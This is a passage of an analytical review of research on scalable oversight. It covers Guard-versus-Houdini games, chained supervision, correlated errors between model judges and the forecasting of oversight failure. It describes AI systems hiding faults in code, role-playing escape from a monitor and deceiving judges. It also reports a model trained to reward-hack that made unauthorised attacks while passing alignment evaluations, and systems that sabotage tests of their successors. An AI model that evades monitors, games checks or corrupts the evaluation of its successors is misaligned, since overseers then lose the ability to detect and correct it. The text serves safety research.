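- game rating = high, if the general rating is above end

The slope is (high − low) / (end − start). A slope of 1.5 means 100 more points of general rating bring 150 more points in the game. Suppose the line starts rising at a general rating of 1150 and stops at 1350, with a low value of 900 and a slope of 1.5. A model with a general rating of 1100 then has a game rating of 900, one at 1250 has 1050, and any model at 1350 or above has 1200.

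The first flat part covers models that can't play the game, like a toddler who doesn't know the legal moves in chess. The last covers models that already play as well as the game allows. Two perfect tic-tac-toe players, for example, will always draw, however intelligent they are. The researchers acknowledge that the middle part may be curved, but they use a straight line for simplicity. They call the whole shape a Double ReLU, after a function common in neural networks that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Subtracting one such function from another produces the two bends.

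The researchers tested the curve's shape on a counting game before applying it to supervision. Two players take turns counting upward from 1, each saying one to four numbers, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by saying "1" and then ending later turns on 6, 11, 16 and 21, because each target is at most four numbers past where the opponent stops. They described the rules to the models, had each model write a program to play, and matched the programs against one another.

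The results showed all three parts of the line: the weakest models' programs were about equally bad, ratings then rose with general capability, and ratings levelled off once models found the winning strategy. At the top, first players had higher ratings than second players, as the rules imply. Some of the weaker models didn't fit the line well, and Engels and colleagues suggest that these models' Arena ratings may partly reflect how much people like their answers.

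The curve was bound to flatten at the end because the game has such a simple winning strategy. The more informative result is that votes on chat answers predicted, at least roughly, which models could write a good counting program. Neither result shows where the curve would bend in a game about supervision, or whether the available models are strong enough to reach the second bend.

For the oversight games, the researchers therefore let the data decide how many bends to include. They used the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for comparing fitted models:

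score = 2 × (number of fitted parameters) − 2 × ln(likelihood)

A lower score is better, so an extra bend has to improve the fit by enough to outweigh the penalty for its extra parameter. With only 14 points on each line, this test could easily miss a real bend, and even where a straight line scores best, the trend may level off just beyond the strongest model.

### Four oversight games

The text of the paper describes the fitted slopes by direction and relative steepness:

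| Game | Amount of data | Guard's slope | Houdini's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Not stated | Upward, the steeper of the two | Upward |
| Debate (main dataset) | 20 questions | Upward | About flat |
| Hidden faults in code | 225 programming problems | Nearly flat | Steep |
| Wargame | 50 games per pair | Upward | About flat |

In Mafia, the Guard model plays five villagers trying to identify one secret Mafia player, played by the Houdini model. Each night the Mafia player removes a villager, and each day the survivors talk and vote to remove a suspect. The villagers lose if only one of them is left with the Mafia player. General capability helped both sides, but it helped Guard more than Houdini.

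If the game opens with a night, the villagers get only two votes, the first among five players and the second among three. Removing players at random would catch the Mafia player in 47% of games (1/5 + 4/5 × 1/3). A Guard that wins half its games may therefore be detecting the Mafia player barely better than chance, and some of these Guards may well have been near that level. In *Hidden role games as a trusted model eval*, GPT-5-mini, which is newer than all 14 models, understood the rules of a similar game but missed very simple inferences.

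Winning at Mafia also takes persuasion, since a villager who spots the liar still has to convince the others. Mirakhor (2026) tries to separate these skills in Among Us, another game with a hidden enemy, using 21 families of models and more than 8,700 games. Players report their beliefs at fixed points in each discussion, which allows separate measures of detection, deception and influence on others, whereas a rating based only on wins combines all three.

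In **Debate**, the Guard is the judge and the Houdini model plays both debaters, a setup modelled on experiments by Kenton and colleagues. The Houdini wins if the judge picks the wrong answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, stronger judges did better, but debater strength made no difference.

As the researchers recognise, the Houdini line is flat largely because the game is designed so that extra skill helps both debaters. It therefore doesn't show how well a weak judge would do against a strong liar whom no other debater opposes.

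The judges' improvement on TruthfulQA is also hard to interpret, because a stronger judge may simply know more of the answers. QuALITY is a better test of whether stronger judges make better use of arguments, because the debaters argue about a story that the judge can't see. The pattern there was similar. But on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, both lines were mostly flat, so the slope depends on the questions even within one game.

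**Hidden faults in code.** The Houdini alters a correct program so that it still passes its tests but gives a wrong result in some rare case. The Guard reviews the program, and the Houdini wins only if the fault works and the Guard doesn't flag it. Guards had a large advantage at the start, and even the strongest Houdinis won only slightly more than half of their games against the weakest Guards. But the Houdinis' ratings rose steeply with general capability, while the Guards' ratings hardly rose.

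The researchers found that stronger models produced more working faults, but that those faults were no harder to notice. The steep slope is therefore not evidence that stronger models are better at hiding faults. In an invented example, a Guard misses half of all working faults. A weak Houdini that produces a working fault in 30% of its attempts wins 15% of its games, and a strong one that produces a working fault in 80% of its attempts wins 40%. The strong Houdini's rating is about 230 points higher, although the Guard detects both players' faults equally well.

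This also limits how far the line can rise. In the example, a Houdini whose faults always worked would win 50% of its games, and could win more only by making the faults harder to notice. The steep slope may therefore end soon after models stop making mistakes in their own alterations. Engels and colleagues add that the faults were simpler than real ones and often obvious to people.

The Guard's rating doesn't penalise false alarms, because a Guard that flagged every program would never lose under the rules for winning.

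**The wargame** is a role-played story about a fictional company, OpenMind, that is close to building a very advanced AI system. The Houdini plays the system, which tries to escape, and the Guard plays its monitor. A third model, the Narrator, decides what happens. In each of five simulated months, both players submit five actions, and the Narrator combines them into a story and tells each player only what that player could know. At the end, the Narrator decides whether the system escaped.

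The Guards' ratings rose with capability, while the Houdinis' ratings stayed mostly constant. The online summary instead describes the Houdinis' ratings as rising, though more slowly and less consistently than the Guards'. In either case, extra capability helped the Guards more than the Houdinis.

### Why the slopes matter more than the gap

If only the general gap mattered, a Guard 200 points behind its Houdini would have the same chance at any level. That is true only if both lines have the same slope. Suppose that two models with a general rating of 1200 have equal game ratings as Guard and Houdini. On the sloping parts of the lines, the Houdini's lead in the game is then

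Houdini's slope × general gap + (Houdini's slope − Guard's slope) × (Guard's general rating − 1200)

The second term grows or shrinks as both models improve, even if the gap between them stays at 200 points. With a slope of 0.5 for the Guard and 1.5 for the Houdini, a Guard at 1200 is 300 game points behind a Houdini at 1400 and wins 15% of the time. Raising both models by 200 points adds 100 points to the Guard's game rating and 300 to the Houdini's, so the Guard falls 500 game points behind and wins 5% of the time. The table compares this case with two others, and the slopes in all three are invented.

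| Guard's slope | Houdini's slope | Guard at 1200, Houdini at 1400 | Guard at 1400, Houdini at 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 15% | 5% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 24% | 24% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 36% | 64% |

In the last row, the Guard goes from losing most games to winning most, although it is still 200 general points weaker than its opponent. The code game resembles the first row, and the wargame resembles the last.

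The starting positions matter too. In the code game, the Guards begin well ahead. If they were 300 points ahead at a general rating of 1200, with slopes of 0.5 for Guards and 1.5 for Houdinis, a model would be equally good in both roles at 1500 and better as a Houdini above that. Engels and colleagues warn of such a reversal unless the Houdinis' line levels off first. They conclude that developers should look for forms of oversight in which the Guard starts ahead and gains more from extra capability than the Houdini does.

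That advice is useful only if the slopes result from the forms of oversight themselves, but they could also result from how the researchers ran the games.

### Models playing a part

Engels and colleagues instructed the models to deceive or escape, but didn't train them to. They explain that many of the 14 models are proprietary, so outsiders can't train them, while instructions work with all of them. They accept that relying on instructions may understate what a truly adversarial model could do.

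The understatement could affect the slopes as well as the overall level. If developers train their stronger models more thoroughly to be honest, those models may put less effort into the Houdini role, which would make the Houdinis' line too flat. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play the wargame, so the researchers left it out. A model that plays but doesn't really try is harder to exclude, because it looks the same as one that lacks the skill.

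The wargame depends on its referee more than the other games do, because the Narrator's opinion is the only standard. Debate questions have known right answers, and in the code game a computer can check whether a fault works. Gemini 2.0 Flash was always the Narrator, and it was also one of the 14 competitors. If it can't tell an excellent escape plan from a fairly good one, a stronger Houdini gains nothing from a better plan, and the Houdinis' line will be flat even if their real abilities differ.

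The transcripts suggest that the Narrator's habits shaped the stories. A scientist named Dr. Anya Sharma appears in 12% of them, as the person the system tries to manipulate. The researchers traced the name to a character on a chatbot website.

They also suggest that the line is flat because all the models tried similar things. The models' profiles looked much alike when the transcripts were scored for eight general strategies, but the Narrator did this scoring too, so it isn't an independent check. They also tried to make the game harder by limiting the number of actions and telling the Narrator to be strict, but the results hardly changed. They say that planning an escape in a story is very different from carrying one out, and that the high escape rates in the game don't support a conclusion about real systems.

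### Few questions and related models

The debate ratings use the least data, with 20 questions per dataset. A judge that is right on 14 of 20 could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 46% to 88%, a range of more than 350 rating points. Pairing the judge with 14 debaters gives 280 verdicts, but on the same 20 questions, so a few unusually easy or hard ones can still distort the result.

Chance matters less in the wargame because each model plays 650 games in each role, with 13 models and 50 games per pair. That is enough to estimate an average win rate near 50% to within the equivalent of about 30 rating points. However, more games would not correct for a biased referee.

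The 14 models are also less varied than they might seem. Five are versions of Llama, and only four have general ratings above 1260. Three of those four belong to Google's Gemini family, so the upper end of every line depends heavily on how Gemini models play. The effect of a trait they share, such as a cautious writing style, could look like an effect of general capability. In the wargame, the Narrator is also a Gemini model and could be biased toward that style.

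### Chatbot Arena as a measure of capability

The slopes also depend on the scale used to measure general capability. Engels and colleagues call Arena ratings imperfect but "a reasonable aggregate measure of model capability". *What is LMArena actually measuring* (LMArena is the website's later name) describes the ratings more narrowly, as a ranking by human preference on tasks that people choose. It also cites research showing that the ratings of leading models have risen linearly with release date and with the logarithm of training compute.

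That regular rise in the ratings is some evidence that they track capability. But over the same years, developers have also learned what kinds of answers people like, and more pleasant answers would raise the ratings in much the same way. *Reevaluating open-ended evaluation of large language models* uses a simulated example to show that models built to maximise their Elo rating can specialise in a few skills and neglect others. The neglected skills could include spotting a liar or a faulty program.

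Developers may also have influenced the ratings more directly. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which Engels and colleagues cite as a reason for caution, Singh and colleagues examined how companies test models on Chatbot Arena before release. They counted as many as 27 models that Meta tested privately in a single month before it released Llama 4, according to Clark (2025) in *Import AI 411*. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits from luck as well as quality. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to forbid companies from withdrawing scores, to limit the number of private models and to publish which models it removes.

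Researchers dispute how much a company gains this way. Singh and colleagues' simulation showed a gain of 100 points from testing 20 versions. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a reply to that result, simulated repeated submissions of the same model and found that even 50 made a negligible difference. It puts the true effect at less than a tenth of what Singh and colleagues claimed, and objects that their result depends entirely on how much they assumed the scores vary.

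The arithmetic supports that objection. The best of 20 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. A gain of 100 points therefore requires scores with a standard deviation of about 54 points, while a standard deviation of 5 would give a gain of only 9. But the reply's simulation covers only identical submissions, whose scores differ only by luck in the voting. Companies can also test versions that really differ and pick the one voters like most. That version's high rating would accurately measure voters' preference but could still exaggerate its general capability.

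An error of 10 points in a model's general rating hardly matters for Engels and colleagues' fitted lines, but an error of 100 would be more than a third of the whole range. Llama 4, the best-known case, wasn't among their models, so it doesn't affect the lines directly. Random errors in the general ratings would make all the fitted slopes too shallow. The 14 ratings have a standard deviation of about 81 points. If random errors with a standard deviation of 40 points were part of that spread, the true slopes would be about a third steeper than the fitted ones.

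Comparisons between the two roles are more reliable than the values of the slopes. Each model has the same Arena rating as Guard and as Houdini, so stretching the scale or adding random error to it changes both slopes in the same proportion. The finding that Guards gain more than Houdinis in Mafia could therefore hold even if the general scale is poor. Forecasts of the Guard's win rate at a given gap would then be unreliable, because they use the actual values of the slopes. They would be even less reliable at the 400-point gaps that Engels and colleagues go on to consider, which are wider than any in their data.

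### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated all four games with models from 2026. The closest extension, *Evaluating red team and blue team capability for AI control*, rates six newer models separately as attackers and monitors and compares those ratings with a general index based on many benchmarks. It finds, with wide error bars, that which side improves faster depends on how carefully the researchers tuned the prompts. If that holds, a slope measured with one set of prompts isn't a fixed property of the game. Researchers would need to put similar effort into preparing both sides before concluding that a form of oversight favours the Guard.

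## Chains in which each supervisor checks a slightly stronger system

If a system is too strong for a supervisor to check directly, a developer could try to work up to it in smaller steps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight, and other researchers call it bootstrapping.

A supervisor has better odds against a system 100 points ahead than against one 400 points ahead. But every step in a chain has to succeed, so the chances multiply. If each of four steps has a 90% chance of success, the chain has a 66% chance.

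### The success formula

Suppose a chain has n steps of equal size. G is the gap in general points between the first supervisor and the final system. D is the final system's game rating as Houdini minus the first supervisor's game rating as Guard. In the simplest case, both fitted lines have a slope of 1, so a model that gains 100 general points also gains 100 game points in either role.

Set the first supervisor's game rating to 0, which makes the final system's rating D. The first system in the chain is only G/n general points above its supervisor, so it is G − G/n points below the final system. Its game rating is therefore D − G + G/n, and this is also its lead over the supervisor. At the next step both players are G/n points stronger, so the lead stays the same all the way up the chain. The Elo formula converts the lead into the supervisor's chance at one step, and raising that to the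 power n gives the chance that all n steps succeed:

p(n) = (1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400))^(−n)

The table works the formula for a general gap of 400 points.

| Steps | Success if D = 0 | Success if D = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 6% |
| 3 | 56% | 3% |
| 4 | 52% | 2% |

G − D is the Guard's head start, meaning how much better a model is as Guard than as Houdini. When D is 0, the head start is 400 points, which exactly offsets the general gap if there is only one step. With two steps, the supervisor is 200 game points ahead at each step and succeeds 76% of the time, so both steps succeed 58% of the time. Adding a third step raises the success rate at each step to 82%, but all three succeed less than 58% of the time.

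When D is 400, the supervisor has no head start, so however small the steps are, it is slightly weaker than the system it checks and has less than an even chance at each one. Splitting the gap into two equal steps raises the chance of success at a single step from 9% to 24%, but both steps succeed only 6% of the time.

### When extra steps help

Chains therefore help only when the game favours the Guard and the gap is wide enough. With a head start of 400 points, two steps beat one once the general gap exceeds about 277 points. With a head start of 100 points, the gap must exceed about 528.

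The benefit can be very large when both the head start and the gap are large. With a head start of 800 points and a general gap of 1,600, a single step succeeds 1% of the time, while a chain of nine steps succeeds 78% of the time. This is the best case for nested oversight, and it requires the Guards to keep their 800-point head start at every level of capability.

Engels and colleagues also analyze extreme values of D. If the final system is far weaker at the game than the first supervisor, the best number of steps depends only on the general gap, at about one step for every 174 points, or nine steps for a gap of 1,500 points. If the final system is far stronger at the game, a single step is best, because the supervisor will probably lose at every step and each extra step adds another chance to fail.

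The 174-point figure is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10. When failures are rare, the chain's chance of failing is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the chance of failing at each step. Making the steps smaller than 174 points raises the overall risk, because the extra steps add more risk than the smaller gaps remove.

If D stays fixed, a larger general gap (G) counterintuitively makes oversight easier, because it gives the Guard a larger head start. In real games, though, a generally stronger system is usually a stronger Houdini too, so D rises along with G.

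### Estimates for the four games

Engels and colleagues applied the method to their four oversight games, using the fitted slopes instead of slopes of 1 and choosing the best number of steps for each game. At a general gap of 400 points, they estimate these success rates:

| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Hidden faults in code | 10.0% |
| Wargame | 9.4% |

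Even with the best choice of chain, three of the four success rates are close to the 9% that the ordinary Elo formula gives a player 400 points behind. Engels and colleagues add in their online summary that the success rate falls almost to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points.

Debate looks much better than the others only because the judge chooses between two answers. A judge who tosses a coin is right 50% of the time, however capable the debaters are. A judge who knows the answer to about 3% of the questions and guesses the rest would be expected to reach debate's 51.7% success rate. The fitted lines don't include this 50% floor, so they can predict success rates below 50% at larger gaps. Guessing also works poorly in a chain, since two guesses in a row are both right only 25% of the time.

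A Guard with no skill could also beat the estimates in Mafia and the code game. It could win about 47% of Mafia games by voting at random, and it would always win the code game by flagging every program. The four percentages therefore can't show which form of oversight is best.

The best number of steps grows with the skill gap in Mafia, debate and the wargame. In the code game, two steps are best for mid-sized gaps, but a single step is better for larger ones because the Guards' head start shrinks along the chain and eventually disappears.

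All four estimates assume that models stay exactly on the fitted lines and that the lines never level off. The researchers also ran only single-step games, in which no model that passed a check went on to supervise another, so they calculated how a chain would perform without testing one.

### Steps that aren't independent

Multiplying the chances is correct only if the result of one step does not affect the next. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that links between real steps could make errors build up or cancel out.

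The table shows how the success rate of the two-step chain, with a 76% chance at each step, changes with the relation between the steps.

| Relation between the steps | Both succeed |
|---|---|
| Independent | 58% |
| Both succeed or both fail | 76% |
| After a first success, the second step's chance is only 60% | 46% |

The steps might succeed or fail together if they all use the same test and that test works on either all models of this generation or none of them. In that case, a long chain is no riskier than a single step. The 46% case could arise if the first supervisor rightly approves an honest model that shares the supervisor's blind spots. That model would then be worse at checking than we would expect from its rating.

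Correlation does more harm if the developer uses several supervisors at each step as a safeguard. Suppose two supervisors each miss 24% of harmful systems, and either one can stop a system. If their misses are independent, both miss only about 6% of harmful systems, and a two-step chain succeeds 89% of the time. If they always miss the same systems, the chain succeeds 58% of the time, the same as with one supervisor per step.

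### How often models share mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most answers simply because both are usually right, so researchers have to allow for that before comparing their mistakes. A standard measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that are each right 90% of the time would be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions if their errors were independent. If they are both right or both wrong on 91%, their similarity is 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refines this measure by counting two different wrong answers as disagreement and by considering the probability each model gives to each answer.

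Researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend.

Newer models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one dataset, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

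effective judges = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

For these three, the result is 1.4. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that a panel of nine models from seven families was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such case. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

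These findings suggest that small steps have a drawback the rating formula leaves out. In Hossain and colleagues' data, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, but a leading model paired with a small open one had only 0.07. A supervisor slightly weaker than the system may therefore make many of the same mistakes. A much weaker supervisor makes different mistakes but many more of them, since the small models were right only 66% of the time.

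Using both kinds of supervisor at each step might help. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5% on one dataset and from 67.3% to 71.3% on another. But GPT, Claude and Grok on their own scored 93.3% on the first dataset, so the gain isn't guaranteed.

A human supervisor's errors might be more independent than those of another model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading models on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3, though that range comes from earlier research on other questions.

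Those studies compare judges with one another, but in a chain the judge also has to mark the work of a system that may resemble it. Goel and colleagues tested the effect of this resemblance by having nine judges mark written answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers allowed for the models' accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had been more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

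Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models were both wrong on a set of four-option questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. A model that judges another's answers therefore accepts many wrong answers that it would have given itself. It also rejects right answers to questions that it gets wrong, so judges underrated models more accurate than themselves. Each supervisor in a chain is likely to make both kinds of error because it is weaker than the system it checks.

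The models in these studies made unintentional mistakes. A system trying to evade its supervisor could do more damage by looking for faults that it would miss if it were the one checking, since a similar supervisor would probably miss them too.

### Small steps in training

Researchers have tried real chains in which each model trains the next rather than checking it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues used a small model's answers to chess puzzles to train a larger model, then used that model's answers to train a still larger one, and so on, with two intermediate models between the first and the last. This worked better than training the final model directly on the smallest model's answers, and the largest final models benefited most.

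The chain helped on chess puzzles because direct training there works best between models of similar size. That isn't true of language tasks, where the chain brought only small improvements. It brought none when the researchers trained models to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. They concluded that simple chains would not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

A more recent experiment found a small loss. In *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026), each student model wrote its own answers and learned from a smaller teacher's feedback on them. The researchers ran eight chains, the longest of which went from a model with 0.5 billion parameters to one with 14 billion through three sizes in between. Every chain did slightly worse than learning directly from the smallest model:

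| Size of final student | Best score with a chain | Best score with one direct step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 60.4% | 61.4% |
| 7 billion | 70.0–71.3% | 72.7% |
| 14 billion | 76.8% | 77.7% |

Longer chains also ended slightly lower than shorter ones. The two experiments used different training methods and tasks, so their results don't contradict each other. In both, a chain that went slightly wrong still produced a useful model. The success formula treats any failed step as total failure, which makes more sense when one of the models might be trying to escape control.

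### Whether a checked system can check the next one

In the oversight games, the Guard wins by stopping the Houdini or catching it doing something harmful, but a win doesn't make the Houdini trustworthy. A model that has just tried and failed to hide a fault in a program should not review other models' programs. Before the chain can continue, the developer has to correct the model or choose another, and then confirm that the new supervisor is honest. The formula omits this stage, in effect assuming that it always succeeds.

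Passing a check is evidence that a system is trustworthy only if untrustworthy systems fail it more often than trustworthy ones. Suppose 80% of candidate systems are trustworthy and the check passes all of them. If it also passes half of the untrustworthy ones, 89% of the systems that pass are trustworthy. If it passes 95% of the untrustworthy ones, the figure is 81%, barely higher than before the check.

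Current tests of behaviour may be closer to the 95% case. The post *training a misaligned reward seeker* describes Hacker-Opus, a model that researchers deliberately trained to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored. It made unauthorised attacks in all of their simulations of recent cybersecurity incidents, while an earlier copy without that training never did. Yet the researchers found it very hard to tell from normal alignment evaluations that anything was wrong.

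A dishonest model that passes can also corrupt later checks. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes a "misalignment cycle", in which a misaligned system influences the training of its successor and sabotages the tests meant to reveal the misalignment. Such a chain is already a failure under the success formula, but the people running it would see check after check pass, as they would with a sound chain.

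Developers already rely on AI systems for most of this checking. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. Those reviewers can correct some false alarms, but they rarely see anything the monitors missed.

Pistillo and colleagues propose planting deliberate flaws in AI systems' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. This would measure how well all the layers work together, including the effect of shared blind spots, without assuming that the layers fail independently and multiplying their separate failure rates. Companies have begun to test their monitors this way, but none has published a comparable test of its human reviewers. The results would probably be too optimistic, because both people and models behave differently when they suspect a test.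 The test would also measure only whether a supervisor can find flaws, and a dishonest supervisor could report every planted flaw and still let its successor through.

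## Whether the curves can support a forecast of oversight failure

Forecasting when oversight will fail requires a scale for capability, a projection of how the gap between supervisor and system will change over the coming years, a curve that relates the gap to the chance of failure, and a count of the occasions when failure would matter. The oversight games provide a version of the curve. The rest has to come from elsewhere, in matching units, because a curve in rating points is no use if progress is measured in hours or benchmark scores.

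### Compute and playing strength

Ratings would be easier to forecast if they depended on something developers plan in advance, such as the computing power they use for training (compute). In some board games they do. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained programs of the AlphaZero type on Connect Four and on Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which each turn ends with rotating a quarter of the board. They rated 1,326 programs in the first game and 714 in the second. Among the strongest programs at each level of compute, they found

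rating gap = 400 × exponent × log10(compute ratio)

with an exponent of 0.55 in both games. Ten times the compute therefore brings about 220 rating points. In 2021 Andy Jones had published similar results for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. Neumann and Gros calculate an exponent of about 1.3 from those results. Jones's own rule of thumb, that a program with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the games, corresponds to an exponent of 1.

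| Game | Exponent | Rating gain from ten times the compute | Compute ratio for a 400-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four and Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 66 |
| Hex, Jones's rule of thumb | 1 | 400 | 10 |
| Hex, Jones's results | 1.3 | 520 | 6 |

Neumann and Gros can't explain why Hex differs. The cause could be the game itself, or it could be that Jones made the networks both deeper and wider, while Neumann and Gros changed only the width. A forecaster who applied the Hex exponent to Connect Four would expect a sixfold increase in compute to produce a 400-point lead, but that lead takes a 66-fold increase.

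In Connect Four, ratings also stopped following the line when programs came within about 10 points of perfect play. The researchers could tell because a solver can play the game perfectly. No such solver exists for supervising an AI system, so nobody knows how far away that point is for oversight.

Even a measure that seems closely tied to skill can fail to predict it. Neumann and Gros also tested how well each program's network evaluated solver-labelled positions, and found that the networks' error poorly predicted how playing strength grew.

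In the formula, the gap depends only on the ratio of the two players' compute. If the same were true of oversight, a developer who always used a supervisor trained with a tenth of the system's compute would keep the gap constant however large both became. A human supervisor gains nothing from additional training compute, so the gap would widen with every increase in the system's compute. How the gap changes would therefore depend partly on the developer's choice of supervisor, so a forecast has to state who or what will be supervising.

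### Recent measures of AI progress

One scale researchers use to track language models' progress is the time horizon, used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes in half its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks now double about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

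An earlier post on the forum LessWrong, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, estimated that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since then. It predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. A doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold a year, so growth had not slowed by November 2026.

Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into a single index. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration on several measures around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. Engels and colleagues used a third scale, the Chatbot Arena ratings.

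Elo ratings, time horizons and indices based on benchmark scores don't convert into one another. An Elo gap predicts how often one player beats another. A time horizon comes from a model working alone, so the ratio of two horizons doesn't give a win rate, and neither does a gap on a benchmark index. A model that is ahead on one scale will usually be ahead on the others, but the size of its lead on one doesn't show the size of its lead on another.

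Researchers can measure the same models on two scales and fit a line between them, as Engels and colleagues did for Arena ratings and game ratings, but the relationship may change over time. If leading models' Arena ratings kept rising at a steady rate while growth in their time horizons sped up, the same yearly gain in Arena points accompanied a tripling of the time horizon before 2024 and a tenfold increase afterwards. A conversion fitted on the older models would then be wrong for the newer ones.

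A single scale also hides uneven progress. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment as well as tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without checkable answers. Supervisors often have to judge this kind of work. If models improve faster at producing work than at judging it, a model supervisor could fall behind even if its general rating keeps pace with that of the system it supervises.

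### How much a small change in pace matters

METR has also estimated how much progress is accelerating at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's conclusion that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks most of the speedup probably comes from AI systems doing AI research, and saw no bottleneck that would stop the speedup from increasing further.

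Suppose a supervisor of fixed skill starts level with the system it checks, and that at the old pace it would fall behind by 100 rating points a year. After two years at the new pace, it would be behind by 260 points at the low end of METR's range, 400 at the central estimate and 600 at the high end. The Elo formula would then give it an expected score of 18%, 9% or 3%. This range reflects only uncertainty about the current pace, not doubts about the formula or about whether the pace will change again.

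Outsiders can't narrow the range by reviewing the evidence themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Extending the curve beyond its data

The curve relating skill gap to oversight failure is based on a narrow range of gaps. The 14 models in the oversight games span only 274 Arena points, so Engels and colleagues' estimates for a 400-point gap are extrapolations. Few of the games come close to even a 274-point gap, since only 8 of the 91 pairs of different models are 200 or more points apart.

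A 400-point gap also requires at least one player rated outside the tested range. A system 400 points above the weakest model would be rated 1503, well above the strongest model tested. If the supervisor were the strongest model, the system would be rated 1777. The forecast then relies on the lines for both roles remaining linear at ratings for which there are no game data.

Ordinary statistical error also grows quickly as the line extends above the average model. When a straight line is fitted to 14 models with these ratings, its standard error is about five times as large 400 points above the average as it is at the average. If the game ratings of individual models scatter around the line by 50 points, the standard error grows from about 13 points to about 70. This calculation assumes that the true relationship is linear, and it covers only one of the two lines.

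Chess results are a reason for caution about the rating formula at large gaps. Weaker human players score better than it predicts and weaker engines score worse, even though very large databases of games are available to check it against.

Abrupt changes would be even harder to predict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". For example, one generation of models could recognise tests reliably when the previous one did not, and a line fitted to earlier models would not predict this.

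### Failures that capability doesn't explain

A forecast from the capability gap also assumes that the gap is what mostly determines failure. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, tested this with nine models acting as safety monitors, from a small Llama model to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Each monitor read the record of a conversation and decided whether a violation had taken place. Xu constructed the cases so that the best possible result was known in advance:

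best possible accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 × distance

Accuracy here is the average of the share of violations caught and the share of harmless records approved. The distance measures how different records of violations look from harmless records, from 0 if they always look exactly alike to 1 if they never look exactly alike.

When the distance was 0, every monitor scored about 50%, which was the best possible score. Some violations show up only in a comparison of two runs of the system, so no supervisor, however capable, can find them from a single record. Giving the supervisor more evidence helps in such cases.

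When the distance was 1, a 20-line program scored 100%, but the monitors averaged only 60.9%. Individual monitors fell short by 30 to 49 percentage points, and the size of the shortfall had no detectable link to a model's capability. The correlation between the shortfall and capability rankings was 0.15, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. With only nine models, the correlation would have to reach about 0.7 to stand out from chance, so the study rules out only a very strong link.

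Giving the monitors a better instruction made far more difference than using a better model. When Xu told them what kind of thing to check, their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. Two monitors with the same rating could therefore have very different failure rates if their instructions differed by a sentence.

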